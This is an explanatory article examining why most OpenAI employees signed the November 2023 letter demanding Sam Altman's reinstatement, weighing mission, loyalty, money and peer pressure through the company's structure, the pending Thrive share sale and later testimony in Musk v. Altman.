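# Why OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return

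## The firing, the letter and what it demanded

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors that they might leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He had his job back within two more days. The signers wrote that the board had damaged the company and its mission and was not competent to run OpenAI. But they also had ties to the people they wanted back, a financial stake in the company, and colleagues who were signing, and any of these could explain why someone signed.

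### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI smarter than humans across the board, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that the work would take billions of dollars in computing power and salaries, so they set up a for-profit arm in which investors and employees could hold stakes with capped returns. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment. Anything above a holder's cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the whole organization. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission.

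Every employee and investor signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter, a short statement of OpenAI's principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Under the company's later operating agreement, duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring plans.

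In 2023 employees held their equity as profit participation units (PPUs), a claim on future profits rather than ordinary stock. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, staff and investors, while Microsoft had a separate minority interest. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders have instead owned ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls. The for-profit arm employed only around 100 people in 2019, so most of the 770 employees of November 2023 had joined a company that already offered equity, under a board that already had the power to put the mission ahead of that equity.

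### From the firing to the return

The board that fired Altman had six members, including Altman himself and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders held no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as president, but he quit the same day.

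The people closest to the decision have denied that the firing was a fight over AI safety, which is how much early coverage treated it. Toner testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, which Fortune (2026) reported as concerning Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. The signers had been given a one-line charge of dishonesty with nothing to check it against, not a choice between a cautious OpenAI and a commercial one.

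Over the weekend, OpenAI's remaining executives pressed the directors to resign and Altman negotiated a return. On Sunday 19 November he came to the office and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's pass. Murati described the direction of the talks as "very bad" in a text message to Altman that day, which The Ringer (2026) reproduced from the trial. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

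Sutskever told employees on Sunday night that Altman would not be coming back, and dozens of them then announced internally that they were quitting, according to a person with knowledge of the situation who spoke to The Information. Microsoft had not yet announced anywhere for them to go. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly around midnight that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit. These employees had other prospects, since rivals were already courting OpenAI's staff and Altman had been talking about a new venture, but they took a bigger risk than anyone who signed the letter on Monday with a Microsoft job in reserve. The report rests on one anonymous source, and the employees who announced they were quitting may not have completed their resignations.

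The letter began circulating on Monday 20 November. By that evening 747 of 770 employees had signed it, including Sutskever, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The three outside directors held out for another day while investors looked into suing them. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said the directors were ready to test whether staff would really quit. On the night of 21–22 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board.

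### One letter, two similar sentences

Press reports quote the letter's central accusation in two forms, and both appear in the same version of the letter. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed that version in full when it had nearly 500 names. The letter's second paragraph ends by telling the directors "Your conduct has made it clear" that they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and its last paragraph begins "Your actions have made it obvious".

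There is no sign that the letter's wording changed as more people signed. BusinessCloud, writing when almost the whole staff had signed, quoted the second paragraph in the same words. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) quotes the signers as saying that the directors "do not have the competence", where the full text has "did not", but this is more likely a copying error than a sign of a second draft.

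### The complaints

Most of the letter is about process. The signers objected to the way the board had fired Altman and removed Brockman, and said it had put all their work in danger. They complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. They did not praise Altman or say that he had been candid. They spoke well only of the "leadership team", the executives who had tried to steady the company over the weekend.

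Later evidence mostly supports the complaint about process. Shear, whom the board itself had chosen, wrote on the day of the letter that the directors had handled the removal "very badly", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* reported. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board, concluded that the old board had given Altman no chance to answer its concerns and had not realised that firing him would destabilise the company. The same review, which Fortune (2024) summarised, found that the directors had broad discretion to fire him, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". A signer could therefore sincerely believe the complaint, even if they also had other motives. But anger at a botched firing is a reason to want an explanation or better directors, and signers needed some further reason to want the same chief executive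 back before anyone had looked into the charge against him.

Written evidence against Altman did exist, despite the letter's complaint. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he testified in October 2025 that most of its screenshots had come from Murati. The complaint may still be accurate, because it concerns what the board had handed over, and the directors seem to have kept the memo to themselves. But at least two signers, Sutskever and Murati, knew far more about the case against Altman than their colleagues did. The other signers were relying heavily on the executives, because the letter's passages about the negotiations describe meetings that most of the staff had not attended.

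### The appeal to the mission

The word "mission" occurs four times in the letter. Three times the signers write "our mission", and each time they pair it with the company or its employees. They say, for example, that the board had undermined "our mission and company" and lacked care for "our mission and employees". The signers never present the mission as conflicting with the interests of the company or its employees, although OpenAI's founding documents allowed for such a conflict and gave the mission priority.

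The fourth use is the board's. The signers reported that the directors had told the executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Many readers found this the most damning line in the letter, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that the remark was made. He said the executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, in words he remembered as even more direct. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, relayed Toner's later account, in which a company lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. Toner called this an intimidation tactic and maintained that even the company's collapse might fit its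 mission.

Toner's answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's own documents. The Charter allows for the mission to succeed through someone else's work, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing. According to Sutskever, the directors briefly discussed a merger with the rival AI company Anthropic that weekend. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but thought that in November 2023 it "definitely" would not. An employee could share that view purely out of concern for humanity, but holding it also meant keeping the company, and everyone's stake in it, intact.

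### The demands and the threat

The signers demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd, a former congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. The settlement fell somewhat short of these demands. Taylor became chairman, but the other new director was the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, one of the people whose competence the signers had denied, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, which Altman rejoined only in March 2024.

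The signers said in the same paragraph that they might leave and that they would. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them of positions "should we choose to join". They then wrote more firmly, "We will take this step imminently, unless" the board met the demands. Reporters tended to repeat only the firmer statement. Data Center Dynamics wrote that staff "will quit", and Hetzner and Ivanova quoted the closing threat without the earlier "may". The paragraph as a whole is a conditional threat that left the signers room to back out. Someone who had not decided to go could sign it without lying, so the 700-odd signatures don't show how many people had decided to leave.

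The threat to move to Microsoft is some evidence that the signers cared more about working with Altman, Brockman and each other than about keeping AGI under the control of a mission-bound board. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it and no duty to OpenAI's Charter. A signer might answer that the team would have continued the mission at Microsoft, or that the threat only had to scare the board into giving in, so that nobody would have to leave.

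The letter didn't mention pay, equity or the Thrive offer, a pending sale in which many signers hoped to sell shares. This is very weak evidence that money did not matter to them. They were writing to directors whose duty was to the mission and who, apart from Sutskever, had no equity, and they knew the public would read the letter too. An appeal to their own finances would have been the worst argument available, and it would have fit poorly with the agreements in which they had put the Charter above their stakes. For the same reason, the passages on the mission are weak evidence of motive, since the drafters had good reason to include them whether or not the mission moved them. A shared letter also can't record 700 people's separate reasons. Each person could only sign it or decline, so a signature showed, at most, support for the demands.

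### Four motives

*Mission* means signing out of a belief that AGI was more likely to benefit humanity with OpenAI intact and Altman in charge. *Loyalty to leaders* means being so attached to Altman, Brockman or the executives who stood by them that the signer would have backed them even if it did the company some harm. *Money* covers the value of a signer's PPUs, the chance to sell them and the security of a well-paid job. *Pressure* means signing because colleagues or managers expected it, or for fear of being one of the few names missing. Someone moved only by pressure would not have signed if the choice had been private. Most signers probably had more than one of these motives, so it is more useful to ask which ones they would not have signed without.

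Pressure could work on someone who did not care whether OpenAI survived. Concern for humanity, loyalty to Altman and financial interest are much harder to separate from one another, because keeping the company alive that week served all three. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote on the Monday that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". An employee who believed this had all three reasons to sign. The motives can be told apart only in unusual cases, such as an employee with a large stake and no fondness for Altman, or a devoted one with no equity to lose.

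## What staff stood to gain or lose

In *OpenAI governance by force*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund estimated that OpenAI's technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year in 2023, about a third of it in cash. Most of the rest came as profit participation units (PPUs). OpenAI had yet to make a profit, so a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay for it.

### How the Thrive offer worked

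Staff had few chances to find out what their equity was worth. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, and in practice employees could sell only when the company arranged a tender offer. It had completed two, in mid-2021 and spring 2023, and the Thrive offer was the third. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), in at least two of the three, OpenAI let each current employee sell up to $10 million of equity and each former employee up to $2 million. Former employees usually had to wait some months longer to sell.

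In the spring sale, investors including Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture capital firm, had paid a price that valued OpenAI at $27 billion. By October, The Information reported that Thrive would lead a new purchase at $80 billion or more, and the figure settled at about $86 billion. The value of an employee's units had roughly tripled in six months. A tender offer involves no new equity, as CNBC (2023) explained, so the money would go to the sellers. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of units, and possibly more.

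The offer was due to end at the beginning of December, about two weeks after the letter went round on 20 November. It was the largest payment many of the eligible employees had ever been offered, and the buyers had not yet sent the money when the letter went round.

### What people said about the sale that weekend

By Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night the outlet updated its story to say that the offer now "appeared safe" because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

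By Monday the talks had failed and Altman seemed bound for Microsoft. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) wrote that an investor had helped draft the letter, that nobody had wired the money for the sale to Thrive, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, a Bloomberg account published in the South China Morning Post, was more cautious. It cited a person with knowledge of the matter who said that Thrive was proceeding on the assumption that it could bring Altman back to OpenAI, and that his absence could put the plan at risk. Bloomberg's account is the more reliable one because it cites a source close to the deal, while Shontell gave none for her verdict. But an employee reading either one would have learned that the sale depended on Altman.

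That gave employees who hoped to sell a reason to want Altman himself back, not just a better board. New directors with a different chief executive might have resolved the complaints about process, but they would not have met Thrive's condition for going ahead.

Some investors were also considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. Bloomberg noted that the move seemed designed to push the board into resigning, so it is poor evidence of what the investors thought the company was worth. A write-down would not have cancelled anyone's PPUs, though it would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The private market for OpenAI shares is better evidence of the company's value. A week before the firing, sellers were offering blocks of shares at prices that implied a valuation above $100 billion. On the Friday of the firing, that market dried up, with hundreds of millions of dollars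 of deals still pending. Staff therefore had good reason to think their equity had lost value.

Heeter and Clark reported that the sale was back on track after Altman's reinstatement. On 1 December, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported that staff had an extra month to decide. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported that investors wanted to buy more shares than were available. The deal had closed by mid-February at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The firing therefore delayed the sale by some weeks but did not lower the price. This doesn't show that investors were paying for Altman alone, because his return also kept the staff, whose threat to leave had been one of the things endangering the sale from Monday onwards.

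### One employee, three outcomes

Suppose an employee had vested PPUs worth $1 million at the $86 billion valuation. At the spring valuation of $27 billion, the same units would have been worth about $314,000, ignoring any units OpenAI had issued since.

| Outcome | Vested PPUs | Unvested PPUs | Future pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | Up to $1 million in cash, if the employee qualifies to sell | Keep vesting at about the same value | Carries on |
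| Altman stays away and OpenAI continues | Probably no sale for now; $314,000 on paper if the price falls back to its spring level, nothing if the company fails | Keep vesting, but at the lower value | Carries on while OpenAI can pay |
| Staff move to Microsoft | A claim on the profits of a company with almost no staff, so close to nothing unless Microsoft pays for it | Lost on leaving, unless Microsoft replaces them | Depends on Microsoft matching it |

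Altman's return is the best outcome for this employee. It is worth $686,000 more than the second outcome if the price falls back to its spring level, and the full $1 million more if OpenAI fails. It is also the only outcome in which the employee could expect cash within weeks. Which of the other two is better depends almost entirely on what Microsoft would have paid for.

Leaving also carried a financial risk that many signers probably did not know about. CNBC later found that OpenAI could bar leavers from future sales if they did not sign a release, and that it claimed the right to buy back their units at "fair market value", which former employees feared could be zero. OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a sale at $0. The terms became widely known in May 2024, when one employee wrote to colleagues of being "shocked and angered", so they are unlikely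 to have swayed many signers the previous November.

### What Microsoft and Salesforce promised

The letter mentioned Microsoft's assurance of jobs for everyone but gave no terms. A day later, on Tuesday 21 November, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told OpenAI's staff in a public post that they had "a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". CNBC (2023) could not establish whether the offer depended on Altman joining Microsoft too. Scott's post cannot have persuaded the 747 people who had signed by Monday evening, though they may have heard something similar in private.

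"Compensation" most naturally means future pay: salary, bonus and new grants of stock. Scott did not mention PPUs that staff had already earned. It is less clear whether his offer covered unvested units, which employees could expect to earn over the next few years, and he did not say at what price Microsoft would match them. Best of AI, summarising a report by Business Insider, gives a typical OpenAI equity package as $2 million over four years. If OpenAI had granted such a package at the spring valuation, it would have been worth about $6.4 million at the $86 billion valuation. Microsoft could have matched either figure and claimed to have honoured the offer.

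Court records from Musk's lawsuit show that the executives were discussing much larger sums in private. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units, according to a report by The Information relayed by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Lightcap counted Sutskever's vested units, so he probably counted everyone else's too. But GeekWire, reporting on Nadella's deposition, described the $25 billion as enough to match employees' compensation and *unvested* equity. Nadella gave nearly the same figure at the trial in May 2026, The American Bazaar reported. The accounts differ on whether Microsoft meant to pay for vested PPUs, which was the most important question for long-serving employees.

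The estimate in the executives' text messages was not an offer to staff. Best of AI describes Microsoft's agreement to match pay as verbal, and some thought it unlikely to happen. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, guessed at the time that Microsoft would replace key employees' "now worthless PPUs" with its own stock, vesting over several years. It guessed that the packages would exceed $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for some time. Even if that generous guess was right, staff would have had to stay at Microsoft for years to collect the stock, whereas Thrive was offering cash for units they had already earned.

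Salesforce's offer was more precise and much narrower. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, promised on Monday to match "full cash & equity OTE" for any OpenAI researcher who had already resigned. OTE, or on-target earnings, is the amount a person makes in a year if they meet their goals. The offer therefore covered future pay, including new stock, but not the PPUs that staff already held. It was limited to researchers, although Benioff extended it to any employee whose US visa was at risk, according to Jones (2023) in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*.

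These offers weaken one version of the money explanation, that people signed because they feared losing a well-paid job. OpenAI's researchers could expect to find similar pay elsewhere within days, with or without Altman, though staff in less sought-after roles had only Microsoft's assurance of a job. But nobody had firmly promised to compensate staff for the equity they had built up at OpenAI, and the surest way to protect it was to keep the company going.

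### How many signers could have sold?

If the Thrive offer were the main reason for the letter, staff who could sell their shares should have been much keener to sign than those who could not. Later sales offer a clue to who could sell. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, summarising the Wall Street Journal.

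The rule predates 2025. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, described the same condition in the December 2024 sale. Only about 400 current and former employees qualified for that sale, when the company employed more than 2,000 people. It is unclear whether the rule already applied in November 2023. Asplund estimates that an engineer with two years at OpenAI had about $8 million of PPUs to sell to Thrive, which would fit such a rule, but Asplund does not mention one.

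If the rule did apply, most of the staff probably could not sell. To sell in late 2023, a person would have needed units issued by late 2021. About 400 people qualified a year later, when the cutoff was late 2022 and so easier to meet, and some of them had already left the company. So probably well below 400 of the roughly 770 current employees could sell to Thrive. Someone who joined in March 2023 and signed the letter that November would have had to wait until the October 2025 sale.

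The conclusion does not depend on the rule, because OpenAI had grown so fast. The Information reported that it had only 400 employees at the time of the spring sale. Even if all of them were still there in November, about 370 of the 770 had joined since, and had served about seven months at most. With equity that vested evenly over four years, they could have earned no more than about a seventh of their first grant, so they had little to sell under any rules.

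Only 23 people had not signed by Monday evening. Even if all 23 were among the roughly 400 newcomers, who could not sell to Thrive, about 94% of the newcomers signed. The figure of 400 is approximate, but it would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion. Being able to sell to Thrive made very little difference to whether someone signed, so the pending sale cannot by itself explain why almost everyone did. It may still have been decisive for some long-serving staff, while their newer colleagues signed for other reasons.

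A broader version of the money explanation passes this test. The newcomer with a $2 million package from the spring could not sell it, but at Thrive's price it had grown to about $6.4 million, roughly 20 years of base pay at $300,000. Almost all of that would vanish if OpenAI collapsed. People who joined later in the year, at a higher valuation, had gained less but could still lose the whole grant. Staff as a group had far more at risk than the $1 billion sale, which was only 4% of their equity by Lightcap's $25 billion valuation. Early and senior employees must have held much of that total, since an even split would have given each person over $30 million. Still, nearly everyone who signed had some financial reason to want OpenAI to survive, and to want Altman back if investors would not support it without him.

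Staff had a financial incentive to sign, but the financial record cannot show whether that was why they signed. If people with larger stakes had been more likely to sign, that would suggest money was a motive, but too few people refused for such a pattern to appear.

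## What signers later said about their reasons

Three signers have explained under oath why they signed, all in *Musk v. Altman*: Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher; Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman; and Mira Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him. All three had left OpenAI by the time they testified, and each said they had signed because the company was in danger, not because they trusted Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity's mission to enrich themselves. Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty, while OpenAI's lawyers emphasized how hastily the board had acted and how little it had checked.

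### A safety researcher who feared Microsoft

Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, attracted by its mission. She left at the end of 2024, when the company dissolved her team, which worked on preparing the world for AGI. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness on 7 May 2026. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury that she had signed the letter only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to AI safety. At the time, she understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

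Of the signers' reasons on record, Campbell's comes closest to being purely about the mission. She thought OpenAI would take more care than Microsoft, where the same people might build the same technology. She could think so without trusting Altman, as long as she trusted Microsoft less.

But the letter Campbell signed threatened a move to Microsoft. Her position makes sense if she expected the board to give in, or if she never meant to go herself, and the letter's wording allowed for either. The letter also demanded that every director resign. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Campbell later worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

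Campbell's account suited Musk because it made Altman's return the less bad option. It also suited Campbell, because it explains why she once asked for Altman back even though she now says OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety. But she also told the jury that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

The size of Campbell's stake in OpenAI is not known. She had been there since 2021, so she must have earned some equity by November 2023 and may have been able to sell it in the Thrive offer. She is almost certainly the Rosemary Campbell who joined eleven other former employees in a court filing in the case in 2025. Another of the twelve, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. If Campbell still held equity when she testified, she was helping the side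 that could have made it worth less, which is a reason to believe her criticism of OpenAI. But her testimony against that interest is weak evidence about her motives in 2023, when bringing Altman back would have protected the same equity.

### The director who changed sides

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the firing. He wrote his memo to make the outside directors aware of Altman's conduct, and he thought they should fire Altman. By early Monday he had signed the letter, and Murati texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that the board was now close to resigning.

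Musk's lawyers asked Ilya Sutskever about his reversal in a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes his answer: "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." On 11 May 2026, he gave the jury the same reason for signing. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes his testimony about the company: "I felt like I put my life into it."

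Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and the author of *The Optimist*, a book about Altman, had written that the staff's reaction astounded Sutskever, who had expected them to cheer. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had not expected cheers, but that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent most of the weekend off the internet and at first did not know that Microsoft was offering to take in Altman and his colleagues.

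Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that day that he "deeply regrets" his part in the board's actions. His later testimony suggests that he still considered Altman dishonest when he signed, but had changed his mind about how much harm removing him would do. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he admitted that he had relied on Murati's information without checking it with the people involved. But he did not withdraw his main charge, and he told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

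Sutskever's reason does not fit neatly under any of the four motives. "Destroyed" could mean a setback for the mission, but he also spoke of feeling "a great deal of ownership of OpenAI" and of caring for it. In the deposition he said he had been "very unhappy" about that weekend's proposal to merge with Anthropic, though such a merger might have served OpenAI's mission. Asked why he opposed it, he answered, "I just didn't want to." This sounds like attachment to the organisation he had helped to build, distinct from both devotion to Altman and concern for humanity.

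Sutskever also had a great deal of money at stake. Heath inferred from Brad Lightcap's texts that Sutskever's vested equity was worth $4 billion in November 2023. Sutskever testified that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion in May 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's valuation rose roughly tenfold between the Thrive offer and the trial, so a $4 billion stake growing at the same rate would have reached about $40 billion. He may have sold some of it, new shares may have diluted it, or Lightcap's figure may have been too high. Even a small part of $4 billion would have given him a strong reason to want the company to survive.

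Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever in the deposition whether he had worried about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," Sutskever said. The question was about Saturday 18 November, two days before the letter, so his denial does not cover the day he signed. On that Saturday he may not yet have believed that OpenAI was in danger. Molo later began to ask about the equity again but withdrew the question. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say what he had thought the equity was worth.

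Ilya Sutskever's vote to fire Altman put his own fortune at risk, but it doesn't prove that he cared little about the money. If he expected the staff to take the news calmly, he may not have known about the risk. By Monday the risk was obvious, and keeping the company alive was good for his finances as well as for everything else he said he cared about.

He also had some interest in how the trial went, since he still owned the stake and, as he said in the deposition, OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Musk's team asked the court to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. The judge refused but gave both sides more freedom in questioning him. His testimony about Altman's honesty hurt OpenAI's case, so he was plainly not just protecting his investment.

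### The first name on the letter

Murati signed first, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She had been complaining about Altman for more than a year. In a September 2022 document, which she apparently shared with him, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos. In recorded testimony that the jury heard on 6 May 2026, she said Altman told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her.

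Yet she said she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said her criticisms were entirely about management. On this account, signing the letter was consistent with those criticisms, because she wanted Altman to lead better but did not want the board to remove him.

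Murati's messages from that weekend support the part of her account about the company falling apart. On the Monday morning she asked Satya Nadella to make a public statement of support for the team, because it was very important that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon". Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Musk had recently started xAI. Murati wrote this privately, within hours of the letter and with no jury to persuade, so it is better evidence of what worried her than anything she said two years later. It does not show why losing researchers mattered so much to her, since their departure would have weakened OpenAI's research, its position against rivals and the value of its equity.

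Other messages make Murati's signature harder to explain. The night before the letter, she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". One complaint in the letter was that the directors had never provided *written* evidence. Murati could sign that sentence truthfully, but most of her colleagues did not know that the first signer had just heard the board's case, or that her own complaints were part of it.

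Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, blames Murati for this. She testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. Field reported Toner's view that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, not realising that her support could decide the outcome. Toner has an obvious interest in spreading the blame for a decision that failed so badly. Murati also has an interest in saying she feared a collapse, because that would explain why she helped build the case against Altman and then led the call for his return. How much equity she held is not public, and she now runs her own AI company.

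### Trusting Altman or fearing the alternative

If the board had found a way to keep OpenAI and its staff together under a different chief executive, signers who trusted Altman would still have wanted him back, while those who only feared the company would break up could have accepted the replacement. Sutskever belongs in the second group, since he had voted for a new chief executive at an intact company. Campbell does too, judging by her reasoning. Murati says she would have preferred Altman in any case, although it would be odd to call this trust when she thought he sometimes deceived her.

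The motives of signers who spoke only at the time are harder to classify. Noam Brown predicted that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern," which someone could believe whether or not they liked the two men. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online to support Altman's reinstatement, which looks more like personal loyalty. Many also posted that OpenAI was nothing without its people, a slogan about the staff as a whole.

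Signers mostly feared that their colleagues would leave if Altman didn't return. Each new signature made a mass exit look more likely, which gave the next person more reason to sign. An employee who would happily have worked for another CEO could still conclude on Monday that the team was leaving and that only Altman's return would stop it. Refusing to sign would not have kept anyone else at OpenAI. Nobody knows how many employees were set on having Altman in particular, but nearly everyone could have signed even if only a minority were.

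The belief that the company could not survive without Altman also came partly from the executives, who had made the same prediction to the board. In a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner argued that employees had been presented with a false choice between Altman's immediate return and the end of the company, and that fear of the company's end led many to support his return. She thought some were thinking of the upcoming tender offer, while others loved their team, needed their job or cared about the work. She also said that people were afraid to go against Altman.

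Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, said in her deposition that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were right, some signers had learned about the firing from the two people with the most to gain from the letter. But McCauley was relaying secondhand reports, and Toner was interpreting the behaviour of people who had just demanded her resignation. Neither can say why a particular employee signed. Toner is still more generous to the staff than one might expect, because she lists money alongside several better reasons and does not claim that it outweighed them.

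Journalists have sometimes given money more weight. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributed the staff's support for Altman to a preference for working at a more traditional start-up, whose commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions. That is a reasonable inference from their incentives, but it comes from a journalist rather than a signer.

### How far to believe them

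Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the letter, and Campbell testified two and a half years after it. Sutskever's memory was patchy. He could not recall how he had reacted to Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI might be consistent with the mission, or say for certain which month he had left the company. Later events may also have affected what the witnesses remembered. By the time Campbell described her fears about safety in 2023, she had seen OpenAI close both of its long-term safety teams. Memory matters less for the central point, because Brown's post and Murati's texts show that, on the day the letter went round, signers were worried about OpenAI breaking up.

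The trial did not settle whose account was right or show whether any signer's explanation was honest. Bloomberg Law reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said the case would come down to "who the jurors are going to believe". But the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to PBS.

Witnesses are less likely to volunteer money than any other motive. Brockman, who was not a signer, had once written in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" Under questioning he said that his primary motivation was the mission, and he conceded that the money "definitely mattered" only after a lawyer confronted him with the entry. By the time of the trial his shares were worth around $30 billion. His answers may have been honest, since a person can care about both. But given how he came to discuss money, the signers' silence about it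 is weak evidence that it didn't motivate them. Campbell and Murati may have had no financial motive, or they may have had one that nobody pressed them to discuss.

The bigger problem is that three witnesses cannot represent more than 700 signers. Two were senior executives who knew the case against Altman, unlike almost all of their colleagues. The third worked on long-term safety, a small part of the company. The lawyers wanted witnesses who could describe Altman's conduct at first hand, which favoured people with complaints about him. Neither side would have had much reason to call an engineer or a salesperson who admired Altman, signed gladly and still works at OpenAI. The testimony therefore probably makes reluctant signers look more common than they were.

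## How the signatures were gathered, and what staff did next

Most signers have never explained their reasons in public. Their conduct is on record, though, starting with how quickly they signed.

### One night and one morning

Nadella announced at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 November that he was hiring Altman, and the letter was first reported at 6:49 a.m., according to time stamps on The Information's news briefings. The signers refer to Microsoft's "newly announced" subsidiary, so the letter must have been finished in the six and a half hours between. The version Neowin printed had about 490 names. The journalist Kara Swisher soon posted a count of 505, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), which was reporting more than 700 by 11:33 a.m. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed.

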